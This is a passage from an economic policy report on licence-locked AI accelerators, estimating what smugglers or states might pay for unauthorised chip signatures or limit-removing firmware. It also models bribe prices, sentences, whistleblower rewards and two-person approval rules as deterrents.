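Firmware without the licence check has none of these limits, so its value depends mainly on how many chips would accept it. It would be useful only for chips sold or updated after licensing began. It would do nothing for the chips that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 (466,000 by Epoch AI's central estimate), because those chips have never had a licence check and their owners have no reason to install one.

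The number of such chips would grow until the manufacturer noticed the release and blocked it. The firmware would free *S* + *qt* chips, where *S* is the number of locked chips already in buyers' hands, *q* is the number smugglers can divert each month, and *t* is the number of months until the block takes effect. At Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, *q* is about 23,000, with a 90% interval of about 9,000 to 63,000. If buyers held no locked chips at the start, a release blocked after six months would free about 140,000.

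The manufacturer might quickly notice an unauthorised release if it kept a tamper-proof log of everything its key had signed and compared the log with its published releases. Otherwise it might find out only when a copy turned up for sale. It could then build new chips to reject the release. The H100's product brief, which Petrie quotes, also lists key revocation, a way to make a chip stop trusting a particular signing key. Neither revocation nor a raised version counter would affect chips whose owners refuse updates.

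A corrupt release could also carry a very high version number. Petrie's design accepts any signed firmware whose version number is higher than the counter stored in the chip, so a routine increase in the counter might not block the release. The manufacturer would have to notice the high number and raise the counter beyond it.

A supply this large would lower the current markup. In late 2025, after smugglers had delivered 280,000 chips in a year, the markup on a B300 was only about $11,000. At that markup, one month's supply of freed chips would bring in about $250 million, some of which would go to the smugglers. At $30,000 a chip, the net value based on April's rent, six months' supply would be worth $4.2 billion.

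A private buyer could not collect most of that value. A company with 10,000 chips would benefit from unlocking its own, but it could charge others only while it kept the file secret, because anyone with a copy could use it for free. A dealer might unlock customers' chips in a closed workshop and charge for each one, but each unlocked chip would contain the firmware, and a rival might extract it. The value of limit-removing firmware to a private buyer is therefore probably closer to that of a permanent licence for its own chips than to the total for the whole country.

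### Limits that Nvidia has imposed before

Nvidia once accidentally released software that removed one of its own limits. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would be left for gamers. A few weeks later Nvidia published a test version of its driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it and kept sharing it.

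Miners generally paid more for unlimited cards than for limited cards of the same model, but had no reason to pay a premium greater than the extra mining income. Programmers found ways round the limiter without Nvidia's help, recovering much of the lost speed in 2021 and all of it in 2022, which reduced the advantage of an unlimited card. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the reason for the price difference. The market for AI computing is much larger and unlikely to end so suddenly, but a cheap technical workaround would also lower the price of a signature.

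Such a workaround should be harder to find for a chip licence. The limiter had to recognise mining while leaving games alone, so programmers could change how the mining software behaved until the limiter no longer detected it. Without a valid licence, a chip does no work at all, so Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build.

The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, shows what buyers pay for a chip with reduced performance. Epoch AI notes that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States blocked them in 2025. These legal chips therefore cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than the $48,000 to $52,000 for the smuggled chips in the two deals by Leslie Zhou and Mike.

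Part of the explanation is that an H100-equivalent measures only the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed on that measure but more memory, which helps when a finished model answers users' questions. Legal buyers also got a warranty and did not risk sanctions. Epoch AI's totals imply a price of about $12,000 for each H20, while the chips in the two smuggling deals ordinarily cost $25,000 to $37,500. The H20 was therefore about 85% slower than the H100, but its price was only a half to two-thirds lower than the ordinary price of the chips in those deals.

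Firmware that lifted a similar performance cap would be worth the difference, roughly $13,000 to $25,000 a chip at ordinary prices, which is well below the value of unlocking a chip that does not run at all. Memory also has a large effect on rents. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and on 28 November EconoTimes put its rent at $6.88 an hour, against $2.95 for the H100. If a regulator capped arithmetic performance but not memory, the owner would still have a fairly useful chip and so less reason to bribe anyone.

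### What else the buyer could do

However valuable the computing, a buyer would not pay more for a signature than for the cheapest substitute. At first the closest substitute would be a smuggled chip from before licensing began, which would run without a signature. Such chips are not hard to find, and Ferreira describes buying one in Shenzhen as a matter of asking the right person. These chips would hold down the price of signatures in a scheme's first years, but less and less as they wore out and fell behind newer models.

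Legal purchases are another substitute. The million chips in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* complied with the export rules, so the legal market has at times been larger than the smuggled one. But in November, Downing found that compliant Nvidia cards were running short in China, and so was rented computing abroad. Some companies now modify gaming processors to run AI models, according to Tom's Hardware.

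Renting abroad was probably the most important alternative until November 2026. It let a Chinese company use the newest chips without smuggling anything. After the new American rule, some providers cut ties with their Chinese customers. According to InternetUA, the head of the cloud company General Compute told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing might return to the market. At two kilowatts a chip, a gigawatt would run about half a million B300s, more chips than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

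The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s across all such customers of a data centre. Data centres linked to work as a unit count as one. Centres that already exceeded the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue.

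A small Chinese company can therefore still rent a few hundred chips abroad legally, and has little reason to pay a signer much more than the foreign rent. A company that needs 10,000 chips in one place would have to find a provider with an American licence or hide its identity. The rule has raised the value of an unauthorised signature for that company, even though the rule has nothing to do with chip licences. Outside China, the rule may be making computing cheaper. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia chips, although Ornn saw only one small dip in rents when the rule came in.

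Chinese chips are improving as a substitute, but from a low base. The chipmaker Cambricon's revenue doubled from a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, about $520 million, in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. 张 cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips will grow by more than 83% in 2026. But analysts quoted by 中财网 put growth in China's supply of computing power at 128% and growth in demand at 417%. On those figures, domestic chips will not soon push down the value of an unauthorised signature.

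The last alternative is to break the lock. If a physical attack costs *K* to develop and *k* for each chip, a buyer with *N* chips will not pay a signer more than *K* + *kN*. Nobody has published a price for such an attack on an AI accelerator. As an illustration, a laboratory that spent $100 million on a method and $2,000 on each chip could unlock 10,000 chips for $120 million. That is about a seventh of what a permanent licence would be worth at November's rent, but ten times the value of a one-week licence. Better physical protection therefore raises the amount a buyer might offer the people who can sign for a chip.

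### Why a state might pay more

A company values computing by what it can earn with it. A government may also want it for weapons, intelligence or national standing, and rental prices don't reflect the value of those uses. The United States has justified its controls by arguing that advanced AI matters to the military balance with China. If Chinese officials agree, they may be willing to pay more than the market rate to get round the controls.

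A government could also count the gains to every firm in the country that copied the limit-removing firmware, which no single company could collect. Removing the limits on 140,000 B300s would add the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or roughly 15% of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. Part of the benefit would be earlier model releases. EconoTimes reported in late November that the American limits could delay the Chinese company Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027, and could stretch the gap between releases at its competitor Moonshot from six months to a year or more.

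The manufacturer's signature might be worth even more to someone attacking chips in American data centres than to someone running smuggled ones. An attacker who could get that signature on their own firmware could write it to steal data or damage equipment, and the chips would accept it if the attacker could deliver it to them. An intelligence service might pay for that even if it had no interest in running extra B300s.

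However, the Chinese government does not seem to want Nvidia's chips at any price. Its customs officers turned away H200s that Washington had approved, to help domestic chipmakers. A government also has alternatives that a company lacks, since it can subsidise Chinese chips and its laboratories may be able to defeat the physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such protection might have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. If a government did buy firmware that removes the limits, it might use it on only a few clusters to keep the manufacturer from noticing, and would then gain much less than the total for the whole country.

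### Low, middle and high cases

The estimates below use rents of $4.86, $7.20 and $10.85 per chip-hour for the low, middle and high cases. The licences cover 10,000 B300s. For weekly licences, the buyer already has the chips and receives renewals for an average of 5, 10 or 50 weeks before the regulator finds out. For a permanent licence, the buyer must spend $80,000 on each chip in the low and middle cases, but already has the locked chips in the high case. The firmware remains unblocked for one, six or twelve months and frees chips worth $11,000, $30,000 or $83,000 each.

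| What the signer releases | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for one week | $8 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| Weekly licences until discovery | $41 million | $121 million | $911 million |
| Permanent licence | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Limit-removing firmware, total for all users | $0.25 billion | $4.2 billion | $23 billion |

The high case for firmware is the least reliable number in the table. It assumes that buyers would take 280,000 extra chips in a year without any fall in rents, which is hard to believe given the low markup of late 2025. None of the cases accounts for a cheaper way to bypass the lock. If the illustrative laboratory attack were available, a buyer with 10,000 chips would pay at most $120 million for any of these releases, unless it wanted the signature for something other than unlocking those chips.

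## What a signer earns and stands to lose

A permanent licence for 10,000 chips could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a buyer, but the buyer would only have to offer the signer enough to make the risk worth taking. For a signer who sees a one-in-four chance of arrest, a rough estimate is $2 million to $4 million.

### The smallest bribe worth taking

Let *b* be the bribe and *p* the chance that the authorities catch the signer. *L* is the value in money of everything the signer would then lose, apart from the bribe, which they would also forfeit. The letter *m*, which stood for the markup earlier, here means the payment the signer would want for doing something they think is wrong, even at no risk. Taking the bribe leaves the signer better off on average if

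(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *L* − *m* > 0.

The reservation bribe, the smallest payment that meets this condition, is therefore

*b* = (*pL* + *m*) / (1 − *p*).

For a signer with $20 million to lose and no scruples (*m* = 0), the reservation bribe is $6.7 million if *p* is 25% and $80 million if *p* is 80%. The bribe rises twelvefold while the risk roughly triples, because a higher *p* raises the expected loss and also lowers the chance of keeping the money.

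That second effect disappears if the buyer can put the bribe where no court will reach it, because the signer then keeps it even after an arrest. *b* falls to *pL* + *m*, and at a *p* of 80%, this signer would settle for $16 million instead of $80 million. Hiding money abroad does not always work. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that authorities have frozen two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank in the case of Willy Sun, a broker who pleaded guilty in the Supermicro prosecution.

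The estimates below set *m* at zero, which makes them too low for most people. Many employees would refuse any price a buyer could realistically offer. But the buyer can look for the signer who minds least, and an intelligence service might find one with a grudge or sympathy for its cause, whose *m* is below zero. The formula also assumes that people judge a gamble by its average result. Most would want more than the formula suggests to risk prison, although someone with heavy debts might take less.

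### Pay at the chipmaker and in the government

The median Nvidia employee received $282,050 in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive, received 129 times as much. The median covers staff worldwide and counts shares at their value on the day they were granted. Nvidia chose its median employee in January 2024 and still uses the same person, so the number is only a rough guide to what its staff now earn.

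An employee who is dismissed also normally forfeits unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026), which reproduces part of Nvidia's annual filing, lists about 188 million of them, worth an average of $81.15 each when granted. At Nvidia's late January 2026 share price of $187.67, they were worth about $35 billion, or an average of almost $900,000 per employee for a workforce of roughly 40,000. The typical employee probably has less, because senior staff hold a disproportionate part of the total.

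Nvidia does not report what its security engineers earn. A senior one could plausibly make $500,000 a year, including $300,000 in shares. Ordinary share grants to Nvidia's executives vest in 16 quarterly instalments over about four years. An engineer on the same schedule who received a new grant every year would, on average, have two years' worth of shares still unvested. Those shares would have been worth $600,000 when granted, and about $1.4 million if they had risen as much as the company average.

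Government licensing officers earn far less. Experienced ones are typically in grades 13 and 14 of the federal General Schedule pay scale, which pay from about $120,000 to nearly $190,000 a year in Washington. They have no shares to lose, and a bribery conviction does not normally cancel their pension, because Congress has limited forfeiture mostly to treason, espionage and similar crimes. An official who sold licences to a foreign intelligence service might lose the pension.

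### What the law allows and what judges have imposed

No American law deals specifically with bribes for chip signatures, so prosecutors would use existing offences. The most important is a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American export controls. A signer might still be liable if the chips were already in China, because the export rules also forbid servicing a product while knowing it was exported illegally, and unlocking a smuggled chip plausibly counts as servicing.

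| Offence | Maximum for one count | Whom it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years and $1 million | Either signer |
| Bribery of a federal official | 15 years and three times the bribe | The official |
| Wire fraud, including kickbacks that cheat an employer | 20 years | The chipmaker's employee |
| Theft of trade secrets | 10 years, or 15 if done to benefit a foreign government | An employee who hands over confidential code |
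| Money laundering | 20 years | Either signer, if they hide the payment |

Prosecutors often combine such charges. In a Florida case over Nvidia chips, the Justice Department listed maximum sentences of 20 years for each export violation, 20 for each money-laundering count and 10 for each smuggling count. A signer tried in Taiwan would face much less, since Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act allows up to five years in prison for sending strategic high-technology goods to restricted destinations without permission.

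Judges rarely impose sentences close to the American maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year, so the extra day means the defendant can be released after about ten months. In the same court district, the charge against two other Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*.

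Cooperation can shorten a sentence further. Alan Hao Hsu's Texas company diverted 1,776 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. After pleading guilty, Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and the company a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that Hsu agreed to help prosecutors and could receive a reduced sentence. Sun has also promised to help them, and will not be sentenced until September 2027.

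Few AI chip cases have led to sentences, so older cases about other technology are a useful supplement. Gregory Muñoz, an insider at the company whose products the scheme obtained, is the closest to a bribed signer. *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida, describes how Muñoz helped to get laboratory research products by fraud for illegal export to China. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison and had to forfeit $100,000. A co-conspirator, Pen Yu, was sentenced to three years and seven months, which the court later cut to two and a half years.

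The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California has reported longer prison terms for two engineers in Los Angeles. Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company, including files on missile-detection technology, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine. Yi-Chi Shih, whom a jury convicted in 2019 over exports of chips with military uses, got 63 months and a $300,000 fine.

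A bribed signer would probably be punished more severely than any of these defendants. Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, tie the recommended prison term for bribery to the value of what the briber obtained. For a licence worth $800 million, the recommendation would reach the legal maximum. This report uses five years as a middle estimate, between the one year in the California case and the 15 years an official could get for one count of bribery.

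### The loss in money

The table values a year in prison at $1 million. This is its weakest assumption, since prison has no market price and some people would give everything they own to avoid it. The table also assumes that each signer would have worked another 15 years at their present pay, but would earn $80,000 a year after a conviction. It discounts future earnings at 5% a year and leaves out taxes.

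| | Licensing officer | Nvidia employee on median pay | Senior security engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $165,000 | $282,050 | $500,000 (assumed) |
| Lost earnings | $0.9 million | $2.1 million | $4.4 million |
| Lost shares | none | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Five years in prison | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fines and lawyers | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
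| **Total loss, *L*** | **$7 million** | **$9 million** | **$12 million** |
| Reservation bribe if *p* = 10% | $0.8 million | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| Reservation bribe if *p* = 25% | $2.3 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Reservation bribe if *p* = 50% | $7 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Reservation bribe if *p* = 80% | $28 million | $36 million | $48 million |
| Reservation bribe if *p* = 95% | $133 million | $171 million | $228 million |

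The engineer earns three times as much as the official but has less than twice as much to lose, because a prison sentence adds the same amount to both losses. With a one-year sentence, the official's loss falls to about $3 million and the engineer's to $8 million. With a 15-year sentence, the official loses $17 million and the engineer $22 million, so the $20 million in the first example is about right for an engineer who expects a very long sentence.

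How likely would capture have to be before a bribe stopped being worthwhile for both sides? Setting *b* equal to the prize *V*, with *m* at zero, gives

*p* = *V* / (*V* + *L*).

The official would need to face a 99% chance of capture to be deterred from signing a permanent licence worth $800 million, and a 63% chance for one week's licences for 10,000 chips, worth about $12 million. If a buyer could break the chips open for $120 million, and so would pay no more than that for firmware, an engineer would need to face a 91% chance.

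Weekly licences also make the signer take the risk every week. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance each week of discovering the fraud, discovery always leads to the official's arrest, and the danger ends when the official stops signing. Over ten weeks the chance of arrest is 65%, and the official would want $13 million for computing worth an average of $79 million to the buyer. Over 30 weeks the official would want $158 million, more than the $116 million the buyer could expect to gain. The two could not agree on a price for more than about 27 weeks.

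Fines that grow with the bribe would have a stronger effect, at least on paper. If a caught signer had to pay *f* times the bribe on top of forfeiting it, the formula would become

*b* = (*pL* + *m*) / (1 − *p* − *fp*).

With a fine of twice the bribe and a *p* of 25%, the engineer's price rises from $4 million to $12 million. Once *p* reaches one-third, no bribe is large enough. A court can fine an official three times the bribe, which lowers that threshold to 25%. But a court can't collect $30 million from somebody who has forfeited a $10 million bribe and has only a house and some savings. The large fine therefore deters only signers who are already rich, and the table's $1 million is closer to what most could pay.

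### How likely is capture?

The only roughly comparable published estimate of the chance of detection is for smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same study gives 10% to 60%. Across the wider range, the smallest bribe the engineer would accept runs from $1.3 million to $48 million.

This estimate differs from *p* because it counts chips, so one large scheme weighs more than hundreds of small ones, and because a scheme can come to light without anybody going to prison. EconoTimes reports, for example, that Steven Chang, the former general manager of Supermicro's Taiwan business, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. But Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender once can reveal all their earlier deals. The same would apply to a signer, whose past approvals would be on record.

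Signing logs should raise *p* because they would give investigators a short list of people who approved a particular file. Investigators of a smuggling ring have to trace boxes through shell companies in several countries. A conviction would still require somebody to notice the unauthorised signature, prove that the signer acted corruptly, and arrest them before they leave the country. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 60% and 80%, *p* is 43% and the engineer's price is about $9 million.

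Logs help most with the first step and much less with proving corruption, because a bribed official can claim to have believed a false application, and a bribed engineer can claim to have missed a few bad lines in a long release. Payment records or a confession would settle the question. If they raised the chance of proof from 60% to 95%, *p* would be 68% and the engineer's price $26 million. A *p* of 68% is still well below the 91% needed against a buyer willing to pay $120 million.

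The signer's estimate of *p* matters more than its true value. A log that nobody appears to check will deter few people, and a buyer is most likely to succeed with an overconfident signer. A foreign government could also lower the real risk by offering a home beyond the reach of American courts. An engineer who accepted would still lose a career and shares worth about $6 million and have to live in exile, but could avoid prison and keep the bribe.

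### Paying people to report

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports. According to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the bill was introduced in April 2025, and the Senate passed it with an amendment by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. It then still needed House approval and the president's signature.

*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a bill that would let a whistleblower receive 10 to 30% of the money collected from a fine that their original information led to. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Whistleblowers would have confidentiality and protection against retaliation. Fines would pay for the programme, which is modelled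 on an existing one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

The size of a reward would depend on how much the government could collect from the violator. A $1 million fine would bring the whistleblower at most $300,000, far less than any reservation bribe in the table. If the government collected $100 million from a cloud company, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million, more than the engineer's price at a *p* of 25%. American authorities might collect nothing from a buyer whose assets are all in China. A signer who reports an offer before anything has happened may also earn nothing, because there may be no violation to fine.

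The bill excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties. A licensing officer who reported a suspicious application would probably get no reward, since spotting such applications is part of the job. The incentive would therefore reach chipmakers' employees more than the officials who approve licences.

A reward for reporting might mainly affect people around the deal, such as brokers and data-centre technicians who can see that smuggled chips are running. Suppose that 20 people know and that each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, which makes the chance of at least one report 33%. If a reward raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, and if every report led to an arrest, the engineer's price would rise from $6 million to about $21 million. It is hard to keep the number who know below 20 when a bribe unlocks 10,000 chips,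 although a buyer in China could limit how many of them know where the licences came from.

### Would higher pay deter bribes?

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that an employer can discourage corruption by paying more than the employee could earn elsewhere, because a dismissed employee then loses the difference. Such pay, called an efficiency wage, raises *L* in the formula, but the signer discounts the extra loss by the chance of being caught. Doubling the licensing officer's pay to $330,000 would add about $1.7 million to *L*. At a *p* of 25%, that would raise the reservation bribe by less than $600,000.

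Matching a large prize would take absurd salaries. For the reservation bribe to equal *V*, the signer's loss must be

*L* = *V* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Against a permanent licence worth $800 million, the official would need to have $200 million at stake even if *p* were 80%. Putting that much at stake through salary would cost almost $19 million a year for each signer. If *p* were 25%, the official would need to have $2.4 billion at stake, which would cost $230 million a year.

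Even very high pay adds little to the reservation bribe compared with the $800 million prize. In January 2026, Nvidia's four named executives below Huang each had unvested shares worth $94 million to $107 million. If one of them were a signer, those shares alone would add $31 million to $36 million to the reservation bribe at a *p* of 25%. That is eight or nine times the engineer's whole price, but less than a twentieth of the prize. Somebody that rich might also care less about a further $40 million than the formula assumes, and so want a larger bribe.

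Evidence from other kinds of corruption also suggests that higher pay needs auditing to reduce corruption. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that during a crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals that began in 1996, better-paid officials bought supplies more cheaply only once audits had settled at an intermediate level. Ghana roughly doubled police salaries in 2010, but Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that officers on its highways then took more in bribes from truck drivers. Both cases involved small sums and frequent opportunities, so they are a rough guide to a single bribe worth millions.

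Deferred pay would be cheaper than a permanent rise. An employer could hold back a bonus of $1 million a year for five years and cancel the unpaid bonuses if an audit exposed a corrupt approval. A signer with five bonuses outstanding would have another $5 million to lose, which would add $1.7 million to the reservation bribe at a *p* of 25% and $20 million at 80%.

Such amounts could matter if the prize were small. At a *p* of 50%, protecting one week's licences for 10,000 chips would require the official to have $12 million to lose. The official already has about $7 million to lose, and either a raise of roughly $480,000 a year or the five deferred bonuses would cover the rest. At a *p* of 80%, the official's present salary would be enough.

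## What economic theory says about bribing two people who must both agree

The simplest argument against a two-person rule is that it only doubles the price of a bribe. A security engineer at the chipmaker who sees a 25% chance of arrest would want about $4 million and a licensing official about $2.3 million, so bribing both would cost about $6.3 million. A permanent licence for 10,000 chips could be worth about a hundred times that.

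This sum is calculated as if each signer were acting alone. But either could confess and name the other, so each adds to the other's risk. If that raised the chance of arrest from 25% to 40%, the engineer would want $8 million and the official $4.7 million, together twice the simple sum. Each can also hold out for more, because the buyer needs both approvals. The buyer also has to approach both people, and either may refuse and call the authorities. The prize is so large that a higher price hardly matters, but the risk of a refusal might.

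### When two approaches are worth the risk

Let *q* now stand for the chance that a signer agrees when approached, and *K* for what the buyer loses if the attempt comes to light. Suppose that the two signers decide independently, that the buyer pays only if both sign, and that any refusal exposes the attempt. Both agree with probability *q*², so the attempt pays on average if

*q*² × (*V* − *b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>) > (1 − *q*²) × *K*.

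If the prize is $560 million, the markup on 10,000 B300s in April, and the two bribes are $20 million each, success brings the buyer $520 million. If *q* is 10%, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and an attempt is profitable on average only if *K* is below about $5 million. If *q* is 50%, one in four succeeds, and the limit rises to about $173 million.

With a single signer and a *q* of 10%, the limit would be $60 million. Adding a second signer raises the buyer's cost by only $20 million, but cuts the loss the buyer can afford to risk by more than 90%.

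*K* differs greatly between buyers. A smuggler who works through a shell company and a hired go-between might lose only a few million dollars. A large Chinese company with customers abroad could face American sanctions that cost it hundreds of millions. The two-person rule is therefore likely to deter established companies more than smugglers.

Suppose the buyer offers each signer $100 million instead of $20 million. If *q* stays at 10%, the extra money is wasted and the limit on *K* falls to $3.6 million. But the prize is so large compared with the bribes that *q* would need to rise only to about 12% to leave the buyer no worse off. The result therefore depends on whether more money raises *q* at all.

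Theory can't settle whether a larger offer would persuade people who refuse $20 million. That sum is already several times the engineer's estimated price, so those who still refuse may be people who would refuse any amount. A huge offer might also look like a police trap. But some people may refuse because they fear prison more than the formula assumes, and more money could persuade them.

The model is harsh on the buyer in assuming that every refusal exposes the attempt. Some people would say no and keep quiet, and the buyer could then try somebody else. If a signer who refuses reports the offer with probability *r*, and there are plenty of signers to try, the chance of finding a willing one before anybody reports is

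*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*).

With *q* at 10% and *r* at 50%, the chance that the bribery succeeds is 18% with one signer and 3% with two. If *r* is 10%, the chance rises to 53% with one and 28% with two. A two-person rule is therefore much weaker than it looks if signers rarely report offers, even when nine in ten of them are honest.

### Holding out, and failing to deliver

Suppose the buyer and the two signers share the gain equally, after covering the $6.3 million the signers need for their risk. Each would get about $185 million. With only one signer, the buyer would have kept about $278 million, so the second signer costs the buyer about $93 million, far more than the second signer's reservation bribe.

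Signers who could make binding agreements with each other might take even more. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that members of a committee could in principle agree to fine anyone who sells a vote too cheaply, and so take the buyer's entire gain. They would need enough money to pay the fines and a way to enforce them, which two corrupt employees are unlikely to have.

Holding out for more money can make the negotiation fail. If each signer secretly demands $300 million, the total exceeds the prize and there is no deal, even though both would have accepted far less. Long bargaining also gives the authorities more time to find out. But holding out cannot by itself make the bribe unprofitable, since signers who together demand more than the prize get nothing.

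The buyer's best protection against a greedy signer is having others to turn to. If any two of ten colleagues can approve a request, the buyer can easily replace one who asks for too much. Two named people who must both approve everything can hold out for much more, but they also have more time to get to know and trust each other.

The parties to a bribe also cannot go to court to enforce it, so whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return. In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) modelled an entrepreneur who pays an official for an illegal favour. Once paid, the official does best to keep the money and do nothing. The entrepreneur foresees this and does not pay, so a one-off deal never happens. If the official delivers first, the entrepreneur has the same incentive not to pay. Deals can go ahead if the two expect to deal again, if a criminal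 organisation enforces the bargain, or if one of them can credibly threaten violence.

Weekly chip licences would let a buyer and a signer build up trust, because either can stop when the other cheats. Firmware that removes a chip's limits would not allow this, because it is extremely valuable and delivered only once. With two signers, the buyer has to solve the problem of trust twice. An intermediary could hold the money until a chip accepts the file, but would be another witness.

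### Why colleagues may agree together

Two people who have shared an office for ten years do not decide independently. Suppose the first signer has a 10% chance of agreeing, as before, but then has a 50% chance of persuading the second. Both now agree in 5% of attempts instead of 1%, and the limit on *K* rises from $5 million to $27 million. The first signer can also sound out the second in vague terms, which a stranger with $20 million cannot easily do, and the second may be less willing to report a friend.

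*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) is the standard account of how such alliances form. It models an employer, a worker, and a supervisor who sees things about the worker that the employer cannot. If the employer could observe every payment, a fixed salary would be enough to get honest reports, because the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. But if the worker can reward the supervisor secretly, the two will send whichever report earns them the most in total and split the proceeds. In Tirole's example, a supervisor samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. Secret rewards make the supervisor's reports worthless, and the employer would do better without a supervisor.

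The secret reward does not have to be money. Tirole's examples include defence contractors who hire the civil servants they dealt with, and foremen who protect their workers in return for a trouble-free shop. Such favours are hard to prove, since the contractor can say it hired the civil servant for their talent. Two signers who approve each other's requests every day have many favours to trade. One might approve a colleague's odd request without asking for a share of any bribe, as the colleague has often done for them.

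*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor not to check. A second signer who accepted such a payment would never have to approve anything they knew to be false, and prosecutors would have trouble telling the crime from laziness. In the model, the employer can ignore such payments if checking takes little effort and is likely to produce information. That condition is plausible for a list of chips but not for a large firmware release.

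Long relationships make such favours easier because each side can repay the other later. Tirole therefore expects organisations to move people between posts, use outside auditors and replace personal judgement with fixed rules. A rule that allows licences only for chips in an audited sales register would leave a signer with less to sell. Tirole also warns that outside inspectors are not foolproof, since a special police force that checks the police must itself be checked.

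### Rewarding one signer for exposing the other

An employer can try to reverse the effect of friendship, so that one signer's corruption makes the other more likely to refuse. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, worked out how large the rewards and punishments would have to be. Two supervisors inspect the same worker, who gains *V* if both give a false report and offers each a bribe *B* to do so. If the reports differ, the employer punishes the liar by an amount *P* and pays the honest supervisor a reward *R*. Each supervisor then faces these payoffs:

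| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | *R* |
| Lie | *B* − *P* | *B* |

If the punishment *P* and the reward *R* are both larger than the bribe *B*, each person does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The worker has to bribe both, so cannot offer each more than *V*/2. A reward and a punishment slightly above *V*/2 are therefore enough.

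For the $560 million prize, the reward and the punishment would each have to exceed $280 million. No government is likely to pay an employee that much, and no employee has that much to lose. For one week's licences for 10,000 chips, worth about $12 million, each would have to exceed $6 million. The official already has about $7 million to lose and the engineer about $12 million, so the punishment is large enough and only the reward is missing. Smaller amounts might be enough against a buyer who offered less than half the prize, but that buyer could raise the offer once the reward became known.

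Real signers usually act one after the other. Kofman and Lawarrée found that if supervisors do not know whether they are first or second, and each expects the other to take the bribe, even an unlimited punishment may not stop them, because neither expects to suffer it. Telling everyone the order does not help. The second supervisor asks for a bribe as large as the reward, the worker pays it, and the first can safely accept a very small one.

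Their solution is to tell the second supervisor "you are second" only some of the time, and to hide from the worker whether this has happened. A supervisor who knows they are second also knows that the first has lied, and can claim the reward by exposing the lie. That supervisor is too expensive for the worker to bribe, and the first supervisor can no longer count on the second to stay quiet. If a second supervisor always checks and learns their position half the time, the conditions in the paper require a reward above two-thirds of *V* and a punishment of at least a third of *V*. For the $12 million licences, the reward would be about $8 million and the punishment about $4 million.

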